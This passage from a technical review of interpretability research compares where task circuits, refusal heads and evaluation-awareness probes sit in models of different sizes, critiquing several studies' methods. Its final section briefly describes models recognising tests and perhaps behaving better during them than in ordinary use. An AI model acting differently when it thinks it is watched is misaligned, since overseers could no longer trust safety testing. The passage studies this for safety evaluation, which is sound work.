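|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 17.1 | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 22.5 | 0.332 | 0.168 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 24.5 | 0.371 | 0.204 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18.15 | 0.217 | 0.126 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32 | 15.4 | 0.232 | 0.090 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
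| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 42 | 25.8 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Both same-generation pairs in the Qwen rows fit stretching closely. The strongest head in Qwen3 1.7B is in the 18th of 28 layers. In Qwen3 4B it is in the 23rd of 36, as stretching predicts. A fixed layer index would put it in the 18th layer, and a fixed distance from the output would put it in the 26th.

The Qwen2.5 pair is more useful because the larger model has fewer layers. Its strongest head is in the 19th of 28 layers, compared with the 25th of 36 in the smaller model. Stretching again predicts the right layer, while a fixed layer index misses by six layers and a fixed distance from the output misses by two. The head's position therefore follows the number of layers rather than parameters. With only two pairs, each differing by eight layers, this is encouraging but limited evidence for stretching on one task.

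The peak is probably not caused by the choice of prompts, at least in Qwen2.5 3B. Bhardia and colleagues repeated the experiment with two-digit and eight-digit numbers, and the same two heads in layer 24 ranked first and second each time.

Path patching revealed a longer chain in two of the Qwen models. In Qwen2.5 3B, a head in layer 20 (relative depth 0.58) feeds the two strongest heads, with effects of 0.149 and 0.105. In Qwen3 1.7B, a head in layer 15 (relative depth 0.57) does the same, with effects of 0.246 and 0.153. In later layers, separate neurons promote "Yes" and "No", at relative depths of 0.86 to 0.89 in Qwen2.5 3B and 0.79 to 0.82 in Qwen3 1.7B. Both models have the same order and similar spacing, but they differ in generation as well as size, and either could affect the spacing.

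Bhardia and colleagues report this branching structure in all four Qwen models, but the evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. The strongest edge they list for the 7B model has an effect of 0.062. The strongest they list for the 4B model has an effect of only 0.019, and it starts from head 22.6 even though 22.5 is the strongest head.

The Llama and Gemma models seem to work differently from the Qwen models. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, can show where the answer first appears. In the Qwen models, the "Yes" and "No" prompts overlapped in the input to the strongest head's layer but separated in the input to the next one, which suggests that the heads in the first of these layers produce the signal. In Llama, the two groups were already separate in the input to layer 13, two layers before the strongest head. In Gemma, they had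 begun to separate by layer 18, seven layers before its strongest head.

This evidence is weaker than a causal test. The plots show only the two directions with the most variation, so the Qwen models could represent the answer earlier, in a direction with less variation that a trained probe would find. Bhardia and colleagues also argue that no small group of heads stands out in Llama or Gemma. That fits Gemma, where the top three effects are 0.083, 0.070 and 0.068, better than it fits Llama, where the strongest head has more than twice the effect of the next, a wider gap than in several of the Qwen models.

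By this measure, the answer appears after about 41% of the layers in Llama and 43% in Gemma, but only after 64% to 69% in the Qwen models. Llama and Gemma are also the two largest models in the study, so a plot of all six against parameter count would show the computation happening earlier in larger models. Within each of the two same-generation Qwen pairs, however, the depth is almost the same in both models.

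## Factual recall and a reported jump to the first layer

Name tracking and number comparison use only information in the prompt. To complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a model also needs a fact stored in its parameters during training. Researchers have located the retrieval of such facts at very different depths. In the largest reported shift, Venkatesh found the most important factual-recall head in layer 4 of a small Qwen2.5 model but in layer 0 of two larger ones.

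### From "France" to "Paris"

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise the usual account of how models do this:

1. If the subject has several tokens, as "Angela Merkel" does, early attention heads gather information about all of them at the last one.
2. MLP blocks in the early and middle layers add facts about the subject at that position. For France, these might include its language, continent and capital. Researchers call this step enrichment.
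3. Later attention heads pick out the fact that the prompt asks for and move it to the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) tested whether the third step depends on the second. Attention extracted the right answer up to 50% less often when the subject's representation was replaced with one from an earlier layer, before enrichment was complete. The attention heads also do more than copy the answer, since when it ranked first in their output, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own representation.

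### Causal tracing in the GPT models

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, located these steps with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that needs three runs. The first run processes the normal prompt and saves every activation. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell which subject the prompt is about. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one saved activation. The indirect effect of an activation $h$ is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the correct answer $o$:

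$$IE = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

where the asterisk marks a noisy run. Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows. The noise cut the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token had the largest effect, 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15 of 48, counting from 0. The effect of the MLP blocks peaked at layer 17, and attention at the last position of the prompt peaked at layer 32. Calculated as (index + 1)/L, these relative depths are 0.33, 0.38 and 0.69.

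The last two peaks are approximate. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive layers' outputs at once, and "layer 17" means layers 13 to 22. Ten layers are 21% of GPT-2 XL but would be 42% of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, so the method can't detect small differences in relative depth between those two models.

Meng and colleagues also traced GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J (6B parameters, 28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (20B, 44 layers). MLP blocks at the subject's last token mattered in all of them, but the peak layer differed between models. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that a model with fewer layers has to read the subject's name in just one or two layers.

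These plots also support the claim in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that the groups of layers involved in recall widen in proportion to a model's depth. The study traced one sentence about the Space Needle in six Pythia models, but only the 12B model gave "Seattle" enough probability for the method to work. The comparison therefore uses only that model and the published plots for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The results are consistent with stretching, but these models come from different families and their layer counts range only from 28 to 48.

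### Where newer models finish retrieving a fact

Hochman and colleagues measured how early the subject's representation is sufficient for the model to answer correctly. They copied the subject's state after a given layer into all later layers, so that no further processing could change it, and found the first layer at which the model still answered correctly. Averaged over 2,000 facts, this was layer 4.61 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 7.97 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, roughly a sixth and just under a quarter of the way up.

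Both figures are earlier than the peaks in GPT-2 XL, but they don't show that newer models recall facts earlier, because the first layer that is good enough will usually come before the layer with the largest effect. The two newer models are also about the same size, so the gap between them isn't evidence about the effect of scale.

Hochman and colleagues also looked for other sets of layers that could retrieve the same fact, and found one for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These sets ended much later, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. In those tests, the skipped layers received activations from a different subject. When they instead received a copy of the correct subject's latest state, the averages rose to 17.7 and 20.9. The same fact can therefore appear at several depths in one model, depending on the intervention, though it's unclear whether models use the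 later sets in normal operation.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison across model families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They ran causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts for each. They also zeroed the attention or MLP outputs in five consecutive layers at the subject's last token. GPT and most Llama models relied mainly on early MLP blocks, while most Qwen2.5 models relied heavily on early attention. This difference remained when every subject was a single token, so early attention in Qwen2.5 must do more than combine the tokens of a subject's name.

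Choe and colleagues studied Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and report no sudden change between 0.5B and 1.5B. But their zeroing experiment would have missed a move from layer 4 to layer 0, because its first group of five layers contains both.

### Six models and three tasks

Venkatesh looked for such a change one head at a time, in three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models. The tasks were name tracking (500 sentences), induction (200 random sequences) and factual recall (493 facts with one-token answers). For name tracking and factual recall, the top head is the one whose removal lowers performance the most. Venkatesh also removed heads in order of importance and counted how many it took for performance to fall by 80%.

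The two families use different attention designs. In multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, several query heads share one set of keys and values, known as a KV head. This saves memory when the model generates text. With $h$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ KV heads in a layer, each KV head serves

$$r = \frac{h}{n_{kv}}$$

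query heads. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 KV heads per layer, so removing one KV head silences six query heads.

The table gives the results, with layers counted from 0. The second column is calculated from the head counts. The factual-recall columns use all the facts each model could answer.

| Model | Query heads per removal | Name tracking: top layer | Name tracking: removals to 80% | Induction: removals to 80% | Facts: top layer | Facts: removals to 80% |
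|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1 | 8 | 5 | over 20 | not given | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1 | 12 | 2 | 22 | 12 | 36 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1 | 16 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

In Qwen2.5, the relative depth of the top factual-recall head falls from 0.21 in the 0.5B model to 0.04 in the 1.5B and 7B models. The relative depth of the top name-tracking head falls from 1.00 to 0.04.

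Venkatesh then removed all the attention heads in layer 0. Factual accuracy fell to 34.5% in the 0.5B model, 1.7% in the 1.5B model and 4.8% in the 7B model. These are relative drops of 36.4%, 97.2% and 92.8%, which imply starting accuracies of about 54%, 61% and 67%. Venkatesh describes this as a phase transition, in which the circuit collapses into a single bottleneck above a critical size, and says grouped-query attention makes this bottleneck possible.

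Some of the published details conflict. The results table gives one removal for factual recall in the 0.5B model, but the text gives eight. Eight is more plausible. Removing all attention in both layers 0 and 4 left this model with an accuracy of 12.7%, a drop of about 77% if the figure is on the same scale as the others, and removing a single head in layer 4 is unlikely to do more damage than that. Venkatesh also attributes the three layer-0 results to the whole layer in one place and to a single KV head in another.

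### Does grouped-query attention explain the jump?

Grouped-query attention can't by itself explain a difference between Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, because both models use it with two KV heads per layer. At most, it could explain why Qwen2.5 differs from Pythia.

The evidence linking grouped-query attention to reliance on early attention is mixed. Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B also use grouped-query attention, yet Choe and colleagues found that they rely on early MLP blocks. Early attention also stood out in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which are older than grouped-query attention. Choe and colleagues also checked the size of the MLP blocks, the number of heads and the vocabulary, but none consistently predicted which models relied on early attention.

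The Qwen2.5 circuits also look more concentrated because each removal disables more of the model. For name tracking, 80% damage requires removing two to five query heads in Pythia and six or seven in Qwen2.5. For factual recall, it requires removing four in Pythia 6.9B and seven in Qwen2.5 7B. For induction, the six removals in Qwen2.5 1.5B could silence as many as 36 query heads, more than the 22 needed in Pythia 1.4B. Factual recall in the smaller Pythia models still seems more spread out when counted in query heads, but the difference is much less consistent than when counted in removals.

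Venkatesh also lists the five most important name-tracking heads in each model. In each of the three Qwen2.5 models, all five are query heads in the same layer that share one KV head. The five entries therefore reflect the same removal, so their being in one layer isn't evidence of strong concentration.

The families differ in other ways that could affect the result. Venkatesh acknowledges that the training data, tokenizer and training method all differ, and that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. Pythia also completed ordinary sentences, while Qwen2.5 answered prompts in a question-and-answer format, so early attention processed different text. Because Pythia runs attention and MLP blocks in parallel, removing first-layer attention disrupts one more MLP block in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia.

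The choice of test facts can change which layer the top factual-recall head is in. In Pythia 1.4B, it is in layer 12 when the test uses every fact the model knows, but in layer 23 when the test uses only the 84 facts that all three Pythia models know. In Pythia 6.9B, it is in layer 4 with the first set and layer 16 with the second. The relative depth changes by 0.46 in the 1.4B model and 0.38 in the 6.9B model. The top heads in Qwen2.5 stayed in place when Venkatesh made the same switch, so the choice of facts doesn't explain the jump, but it does make the comparison with Pythia less reliable.

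A phase transition is also hard to establish with three models. Only one is below the supposed threshold, and the two above it both have 28 layers, so the results don't cover deeper models. Testing Qwen2.5 3B and 14B, which have more layers, would help.

### Does removing first-layer attention break the whole model?

The layer-0 results may have a simpler explanation. Every later layer builds on the first layer's output, so removing the first layer's attention may damage the model's general ability to process text. The model would then fail at most tasks, including recalling capitals and tracking names.

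In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) removed the attention from one layer of GPT-2 at a time and measured perplexity on four collections of ordinary text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and removing attention from the first layer raised it far more than removing it from any later layer. *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that removing a single head in layer 0, the first layer, raised GPT-2's perplexity from 5.47 to 7.27, while removing most of the other 143 heads had little effect. A search for the head whose removal does the most damage could therefore point to layer 0 in GPT-2 for many unrelated tasks.

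The heads that Venkatesh found fit this explanation. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the top head for facts and the top head for name tracking both use the second KV head in layer 0, and in the 7B model both use the first KV head in that layer. But in the 0.5B model, the two top heads are in different layers. Recalling a capital and working out who received a drink have little in common, so a component vital to both probably does something more general.

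It is also unlikely that either circuit moved to layer 0 as a whole. An attention head there receives only the token embeddings, before any MLP block has enriched "France". In the drink example, a layer-0 head could be a duplicate-token head but not a name mover, because name movers depend on heads in earlier layers. The component whose removal does the most damage may be one that the rest of the circuit depends on.

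In Venkatesh's control experiments, removing a random head from a middle layer did not harm name tracking, and removing heads from other layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B improved factual accuracy. So the damage doesn't come from removing just any head, but these controls can't show whether layer 0 is special for these tasks or for all text. Comparing layer 0 with later layers is also a lenient test, because attention may matter less there. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) found that removing all attention from a given layer onwards sometimes had only a small effect when the cut fell in the top 30% of layers, but a much larger one when it came earlier.

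Some evidence points to a more specific role. After Venkatesh removed the top name-tracking head from Qwen2.5 1.5B, the logit difference between the correct and the wrong name fell from 1.368 to −1.030, which means the model now favoured the wrong name. A model that simply could no longer use the prompt would probably have no preference, and its difference would be near zero. However, the wrong name appears twice in these prompts and the right one only once, so a damaged model that favoured repeated words would also choose wrongly. In the 7B model, the difference ended up near zero, at 0.082.

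Hochman and colleagues provide better evidence for a specific role because they replaced the subject's activations with those of another subject instead of removing a component. In about 15% of the routes they found in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, attention had to carry correct information about the subject to later tokens as early as layer 0. This surprised them because the model should not have retrieved the fact by then. First-layer attention may help recall some facts, but a role in 15% of routes is far from a bottleneck for nearly all facts.

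The missing control is to remove the same KV head from each Qwen2.5 model and measure the model's loss on unrelated text. If the loss rises sharply in the 1.5B and 7B models but not in the 0.5B model, the models differ in how they process text in general, not in where they recall facts. If the loss barely changes while factual accuracy collapses, Venkatesh's interpretation becomes much more convincing. A more selective test would replace the head's output with its output on "The capital of Poland is", which changes only the information about the country and leaves the head's general function mostly intact.

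## Refusal heads reported deeper in larger models

Venkatesh's results put the most important heads of two larger Qwen2.5 models in the first layer. By contrast, Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, reports that the attention heads that help a model decide whether to refuse a request are deeper in larger models. In the proposed circuit, a head in the middle layers, called the gate, passes on the model's detection of sensitive content. Heads in later layers, called amplifiers, strengthen that signal until it favours a refusal.

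In all four same-generation pairs compared, the most likely gate is deeper in the larger model. Its relative depth rises from 0.50 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.90 in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.47 in Qwen3 8B to 0.88 in Qwen3 32B, from 0.33 in Phi-4-mini (3.8B) to 0.79 in Phi-4 (14B), and from 0.89 in Qwen2.5 7B to 0.99 in Qwen2.5 72B.

Stretching predicts no change in relative depth, so these figures would be strong evidence against it if the heads in each pair did the same job. The figures don't fit a fixed distance from the output either, because the most likely gate in Gemma 2 2B has 12 layers after it, while the one in the 9B model has only three.

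### How the search picks a head

Frank ran the models on 120 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair is about something the model might refuse to discuss, and the other is a control with similar wording. For example, "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" is paired with "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?". One set of prompts is about Chinese politics and another about harmful requests.

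The main test, interchange, is a form of activation patching. It uses a continuation that belongs to the control prompt and measures its negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is higher the less likely the model finds the text. The NLL is higher after the sensitive prompt than after the control, and the test asks how much of that gap depends on one head. The head's necessity is the share of the gap that closes when its activation from the control prompt replaces its activation on the sensitive one:

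$$\text{necessity}(h) = \frac{\text{NLL}(s) - \text{NLL}(s;\; a_h := a_h^c)}{\text{NLL}(s) - \text{NLL}(c)}$$

Here $s$ and $c$ are the sensitive and control prompts, $a_h$ is the head's activation at the last token of the prompt, $a_h^c$ is its value on the control, and each term is an average over the prompt pairs. For example, if the NLL is 3 after the sensitive prompts and 2 after the controls, and the swap lowers the sensitive-prompt NLL to 2.916, the head's necessity is 8.4%.

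The sufficiency test does the reverse, patching the head's activation from the sensitive prompt into the control run and measuring whether the control's continuation becomes less likely. A gate should pass both tests. A head that passes only the necessity test is an amplifier, because it can strengthen an existing signal but can't start one.

A separate measure, the directional intervention, removes only the part of a head's output that lies along a direction separating sensitive prompts from controls. The effect is the resulting fall in the negative log-likelihood of the control's continuation, in nats per token. A fall of 0.69 nats means the model assigns each token about twice the probability, on average.

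### The same models by two measures

The table compares the head that Frank selected by interchange with the one with the largest directional effect. Layers are numbered from 0, and relative depth is the layer index divided by the number of layers, as in the paper. The depths in the second-to-last column and the two interchange depths for the Phi models are calculated from the published layer numbers.

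| Model | Layers | Interchange: layer | Interchange: depth | Necessity | Directional: layer | Directional: depth | Effect (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 13 | 0.50 | 8.4% | 13 | 0.50 | 1.015 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 38 | 0.90 | 1.9% | 24 | 0.57 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 17 | 0.47 | 1.1% | 22 | 0.61 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 56 | 0.88 | 3.2% | 56 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
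| Phi-4-mini | 32 | 13 | 0.41 | 3.4% | 13 | 0.41 | 1.422 |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 2.6% | 24 | 0.60 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 25 | 0.89 | 2.4% | 18 | 0.64 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 79 | 0.99 | 1.3% | 77 | 0.96 | 0.016 |

The Phi depths here differ from the published ones because the published depths don't match the models' layer counts. For Phi-4-mini, placing a layer-13 head at 0.33 implies about 40 layers, but *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives 32 layers with 24 query heads each, which agrees with Frank's own count of 768 heads. For Phi-4, the published 0.79 implies 48 layers. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives 40 for Phi-3-medium, whose design Phi-4 closely follows, and with 40 layers the head is at 0.95. The correction increases the reported shift from 0.46 to 0.54.

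The directional measure also puts the top head deeper in the larger model of every pair, but the shift is smaller than under the other measure in three of the four pairs. It drops from 0.40 to 0.07 in Gemma 2, from 0.40 to 0.26 in Qwen3 and from 0.54 to 0.19 in Phi. In Qwen2.5 it grows from 0.09 to 0.32. The average falls from 0.36 to 0.21.

The remaining shift in Gemma 2 is less than two layers of the 26-layer model, close to what we would expect from stretching. The larger shift in Qwen2.5 is hard to trust because the top directional effect among the heads Frank tested in the 72B model is only 0.016 nats per token, so a little noise could change which head ranks first. The interchange shift in Qwen2.5 is also weak evidence because the head in the 7B model is already at a relative depth of 0.89, which leaves almost no room to move deeper.

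In the other three pairs, the directional effect is also weaker in the larger model, by a factor of 17 in Phi, 8 in Gemma 2 and 1.3 in Qwen3. Frank takes this to mean that larger models spread the computation over more heads. If so, the strongest head's position describes a larger model's circuit less well than a smaller one's. A centre of mass would be more informative, but the published tables list only the top head by each measure.

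### Late heads in models of every size

Frank studied twelve models, but only three in detail: Gemma 2 2B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3 8B. In those three, Frank removed the gate and measured how much selected later heads then contributed to a refusal. Ten of the 14 later heads clearly contributed less, which is good evidence that the gate feeds at least some of them. Frank did not run this check on the other nine models, which include the larger model of every pair.

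Whether a model's candidate is in the middle or near the output depends more on how closely Frank examined the model than on its size. The three models that Frank studied in detail have their gates at relative depths of 0.41 to 0.50. The other five models in the table have their candidates at 0.88 to 0.99, and one of them is Qwen2.5 7B, which is no larger than Qwen3 8B. Two more small models outside the four pairs, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, fit the pattern, with the selected head in the last layer. GLM-Z1 9B is an exception, with its candidate in layer 19, near the middle.

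The way candidates reached the interchange test could explain this. In the nine less-studied models, Frank first screened heads by direct logit attribution (DLA), which measures how strongly a head's output pushes the final prediction towards refusal:

$$\text{DLA}_h = (w_{\text{refusal}} - w_{\text{answer}})^{\top} x_h$$

Here $x_h$ is the head's output after the final rescaling step, and the two $w$ vectors convert the residual stream into scores for refusal tokens and for the start of a normal answer. The formula leaves out any effect a head has through later heads. It should therefore rank amplifiers and other late heads above a gate, whose effect is mostly indirect.

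In Qwen3 8B, the heads with the highest DLA scores were mainly in layers 28 to 35. The gate, a head in layer 17, ranked between 177th and 294th of 1,152 heads, depending on which tokens represented refusal and a normal answer. Frank found it only because it ranked sixth on a different measure, the directional intervention. If Frank had screened this model the same way as the larger ones, the gate would probably never have reached the interchange test. Gemma 2 9B or Qwen3 32B could have a gate in its middle layers that Frank missed for the same reason.

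The three measures give very different depths for the top head even within Qwen3 8B. It is in layer 35 (relative depth 0.97) by DLA, layer 22 (0.61) by the directional intervention and layer 17 (0.47) by interchange. That range of 0.50 is wider than the reported shift between Qwen3 8B and 32B.

The selected heads may also serve different functions in different models. For the twelve-model comparison, Frank chose the tested head with the largest sum of necessity and sufficiency, without requiring both to be positive. A head can therefore be selected for necessity alone, which by Frank's definition makes it an amplifier. Since amplifiers come after the gate, comparing a gate in a small model with an amplifier in a large one would show a shift in depth even if neither type of head had moved.

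The selected head in Qwen2.5 72B can't be a gate in the sense described, because it is in layer 79, the last of the model's 80 layers, and no later attention head can strengthen its signal. The candidates in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B have the same problem. These heads may well affect the answer, but they can't start a chain of attention heads.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds heads associated with refusal near the output in some model families. It looked for heads whose output aligns with a direction common to refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety. The highest-scoring heads were at relative depths of 0.80 or more in its Llama and Qwen models but between 0.12 and 0.60 in its Gemma model. The Gemma range includes the head that Frank's directional measure selects in Gemma 2 9B (0.57) but not the one that interchange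 selects (0.90). This comparison is loose because alignment with a refusal direction is a different measure from either of Frank's. The results still suggest that refusal heads can be late in one family and not in another, whatever the effect of model size.

### What happens when the screen or the prompts change

The choice of initial screen can greatly change the depth at which a head is reported. In Llama 3.3 70B, the DLA screen nominated a head in layer 77 of 80, with a necessity of 1.3%. A second screen, which looked for heads whose contribution changes when the same request is rewritten, nominated one in layer 26, with a necessity of 2.0%. Frank listed the head in layer 26, which the DLA screen had missed, because it did better on the interchange test. The larger models in the four pairs might also have stronger candidates in earlier layers, but Frank screened those models only with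 DLA.

The number of prompts can affect the selected head's depth as much as the screen does. In Llama 3.2 3B, the selected head was in layer 13 of 28 with 16 prompt pairs and in layer 27 with 120. Its relative depth rose from 0.46 to 0.96, a larger change than in three of the four comparisons between model sizes.

The two Llama models come from different releases, so they aren't one of Frank's same-generation pairs. They are still a useful illustration because either head in the small model could be compared with either head in the large one. The table gives the relative depth in the 3B model, then in the 70B model.

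| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 77 | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13 (16 prompt pairs) | 0.46 to 0.96: deeper | 0.46 to 0.33: earlier |
| Layer 27 (120 prompt pairs) | 0.96 to 0.96: unchanged | 0.96 to 0.33: earlier |

The same two models can therefore support any of the three published claims about size and depth. Frank's final table implies the combination of 120 prompt pairs and the stronger candidate in the 70B model. With that combination, the head moves earlier by 0.64, which is a larger shift than any in the other direction.

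After the change in Llama 3.2 3B, Frank used at least 120 prompt pairs for the main results. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the choice of head stops changing by 120 pairs. The best evidence of stability comes from Qwen3 8B, where Frank found the gate with 24 prompt pairs and confirmed it with a separate set of 32 and the full set of 120. When Frank resampled the 24 pairs 2,000 times, the ten highest-ranked heads by interchange stayed the same. The ten highest by DLA, which was used to choose the heads to test in the larger models, were less stable. Their overlap was 0.66, which means that two lists of ten shared about eight heads.

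### How much the four pairs can support

If model size had no effect and each pair were equally likely to shift either way, all four would shift deeper one time in 16 (0.0625), just above the conventional 5% threshold. The chance that all four would shift in the same direction, whether deeper or shallower, is one in eight. Two of the four pairs are not fully independent, because both are Qwen models and may share training data and design choices. The calculation also assumes that the search itself is no more likely to pick a late head in a larger model than in a smaller one.

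The directional measure agrees in all four pairs. This adds some support, but less than four new pairs would, because the measure uses the same eight models and selects the same head as interchange in three of them.

Frank describes the selected position as deeper in the larger model in each of the four pairs, but doesn't assume that the heads are counterparts. Frank didn't test whether the pattern holds for a different target, such as another continuation. An earlier version of the paper suggested that larger models need more layers to detect sensitive content before a gate can act on it. The current version drops this explanation and says that the results don't establish why the depth changes. Testing that explanation would require finding where detection happens in both models of a pair and checking whether the gap between detection and the gate stays about the same.

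The Qwen3 pair is the strongest case for a real shift. In the 32B model, the same head in layer 56 ranks highest on both measures, and its directional effect is nearly as large as that of the top head in the 8B model. Its necessity is 3.2%, compared with 1.1% for the 8B model's gate. Even if this head corresponds to the 8B model's amplifier in layer 22 rather than its gate, the relative depth still rises from 0.61 to 0.88.

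But nobody has shown that the head in layer 56 does the job of the 8B model's gate or its top amplifier. If the circuit stretches with model depth, the gate should be at about layer 30 of the 32B model and the top amplifier at about layer 39. A direct test would be to run interchange on every head from layer 25 to layer 45, whatever its DLA score, and then remove any head that passes both tests to see whether later heads respond. If a head near layer 30 behaved like the smaller model's gate, the reported shift in Qwen3 would be a result of how the heads were searched for, not of a change in the circuit.

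## Evaluation awareness reported earlier in larger models

Frank's refusal heads appeared deeper in larger models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* reports the opposite trend for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In it, Archit Manek probed 11 models from three families. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the layer where the probe best separated test prompts from ordinary ones was near the output in smaller models and much nearer the input in the largest ones. Evaluation awareness matters for safety testing because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than in ordinary use.

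### A direction built from 203 pairs

The method comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to Llama 3.3 70B. It uses 203 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask the same multiple-choice question, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation? (A) Yes (B) No", but one ends with the answer "A" and the other with "B". One answer counts as evaluation and the other as deployment, meaning ordinary use. Manek computed the probe at each layer by averaging the residual stream at the answer token over the evaluation versions, subtracting the average over the deployment versions and scaling the resulting direction to length 1.

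The test set contains 400 other prompts, half from evaluations and half from deployment. Each prompt's score $s$ at a given layer is the average, over all its tokens, of how far the activation points along the probe direction. The measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen deployment prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen evaluation prompt:

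$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{deploy}}) > s(x_{\text{eval}})\big)$$

A probe that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. With 200 prompts of each kind there are 40,000 pairings, so an AUROC of 0.754 means the deployment prompt scores higher in 30,160 of them.

The table gives the layer with the highest AUROC in each model. Layer numbers start at 1 and are calculated from the published relative depths. The last column shows how often each model was right when asked directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment. Guessing would score about 0.5.

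| Model | Layers | Peak depth | Peak layer | AUROC at peak | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 0.33 | 8 | 0.711 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0.96 | 27 | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 0.97 | 35 | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 0.56 | 15 or 16 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 0.021 | 1 | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 0.031 | 2 | 0.730 | 0.588 |
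| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.885 | 23 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 0.976 | 41 | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 0.304 | 14 | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 0.375 | 6 | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 0.43 | 12 | 0.694 | 0.515 |

Larger models tend to peak earlier, but the trend is irregular. The smallest Qwen model peaks a third of the way through its layers, and both Llama models peak in the middle layers. Across the six Qwen models, the rank correlation between size and peak depth is −0.54, weaker than the −0.89 or so needed for significance at the 5% level with six models. Most of the evidence for a shift towards the input comes from Qwen2.5 14B and 32B and Gemma 2 27B.

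### A peak before the first layer has done anything

Manek counts layers from 1 and reads the residual stream as it enters a layer, before attention. By that description, the peak in Qwen2.5 14B is at the token embedding, before any attention or MLP block has modified it. The peak in the 32B model is after one layer.

At the embedding, a token has the same vector wherever it occurs, so a prompt's score is an average of fixed values, one per token, and shuffling the words would not change it. A peak there would mean that the probe separates the prompts best when it uses only which words they contain.

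The probe direction itself is also peculiar at this point. The question can't have influenced the answer token yet, so that token's activation is either the embedding of "A" or the embedding of "B", written $E_A$ and $E_B$. If "A" is the evaluation answer in $m$ of the 203 pairs, the difference between the two averages is

$$\bar h_{\text{eval}} - \bar h_{\text{deploy}} = \frac{2m - 203}{203}\,(E_A - E_B)$$

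Nguyen and colleagues balanced the two letters so that the letter wouldn't matter. That should work in later layers, where the answer token has picked up information from the question. At the embedding, the token carries only the letter, and with an odd number of pairs the two averages can't be exactly equal. Scaling their small difference to length 1 always gives the direction between "A" and "B", whatever $m$ is. The probe would therefore rank prompts by whether their tokens resemble the letter "A" more than the letter "B". It could still reach an AUROC of 0.754 if the vocabularies of the two sets of prompts happen to differ along this direction, but it would not be detecting any representation of being tested.

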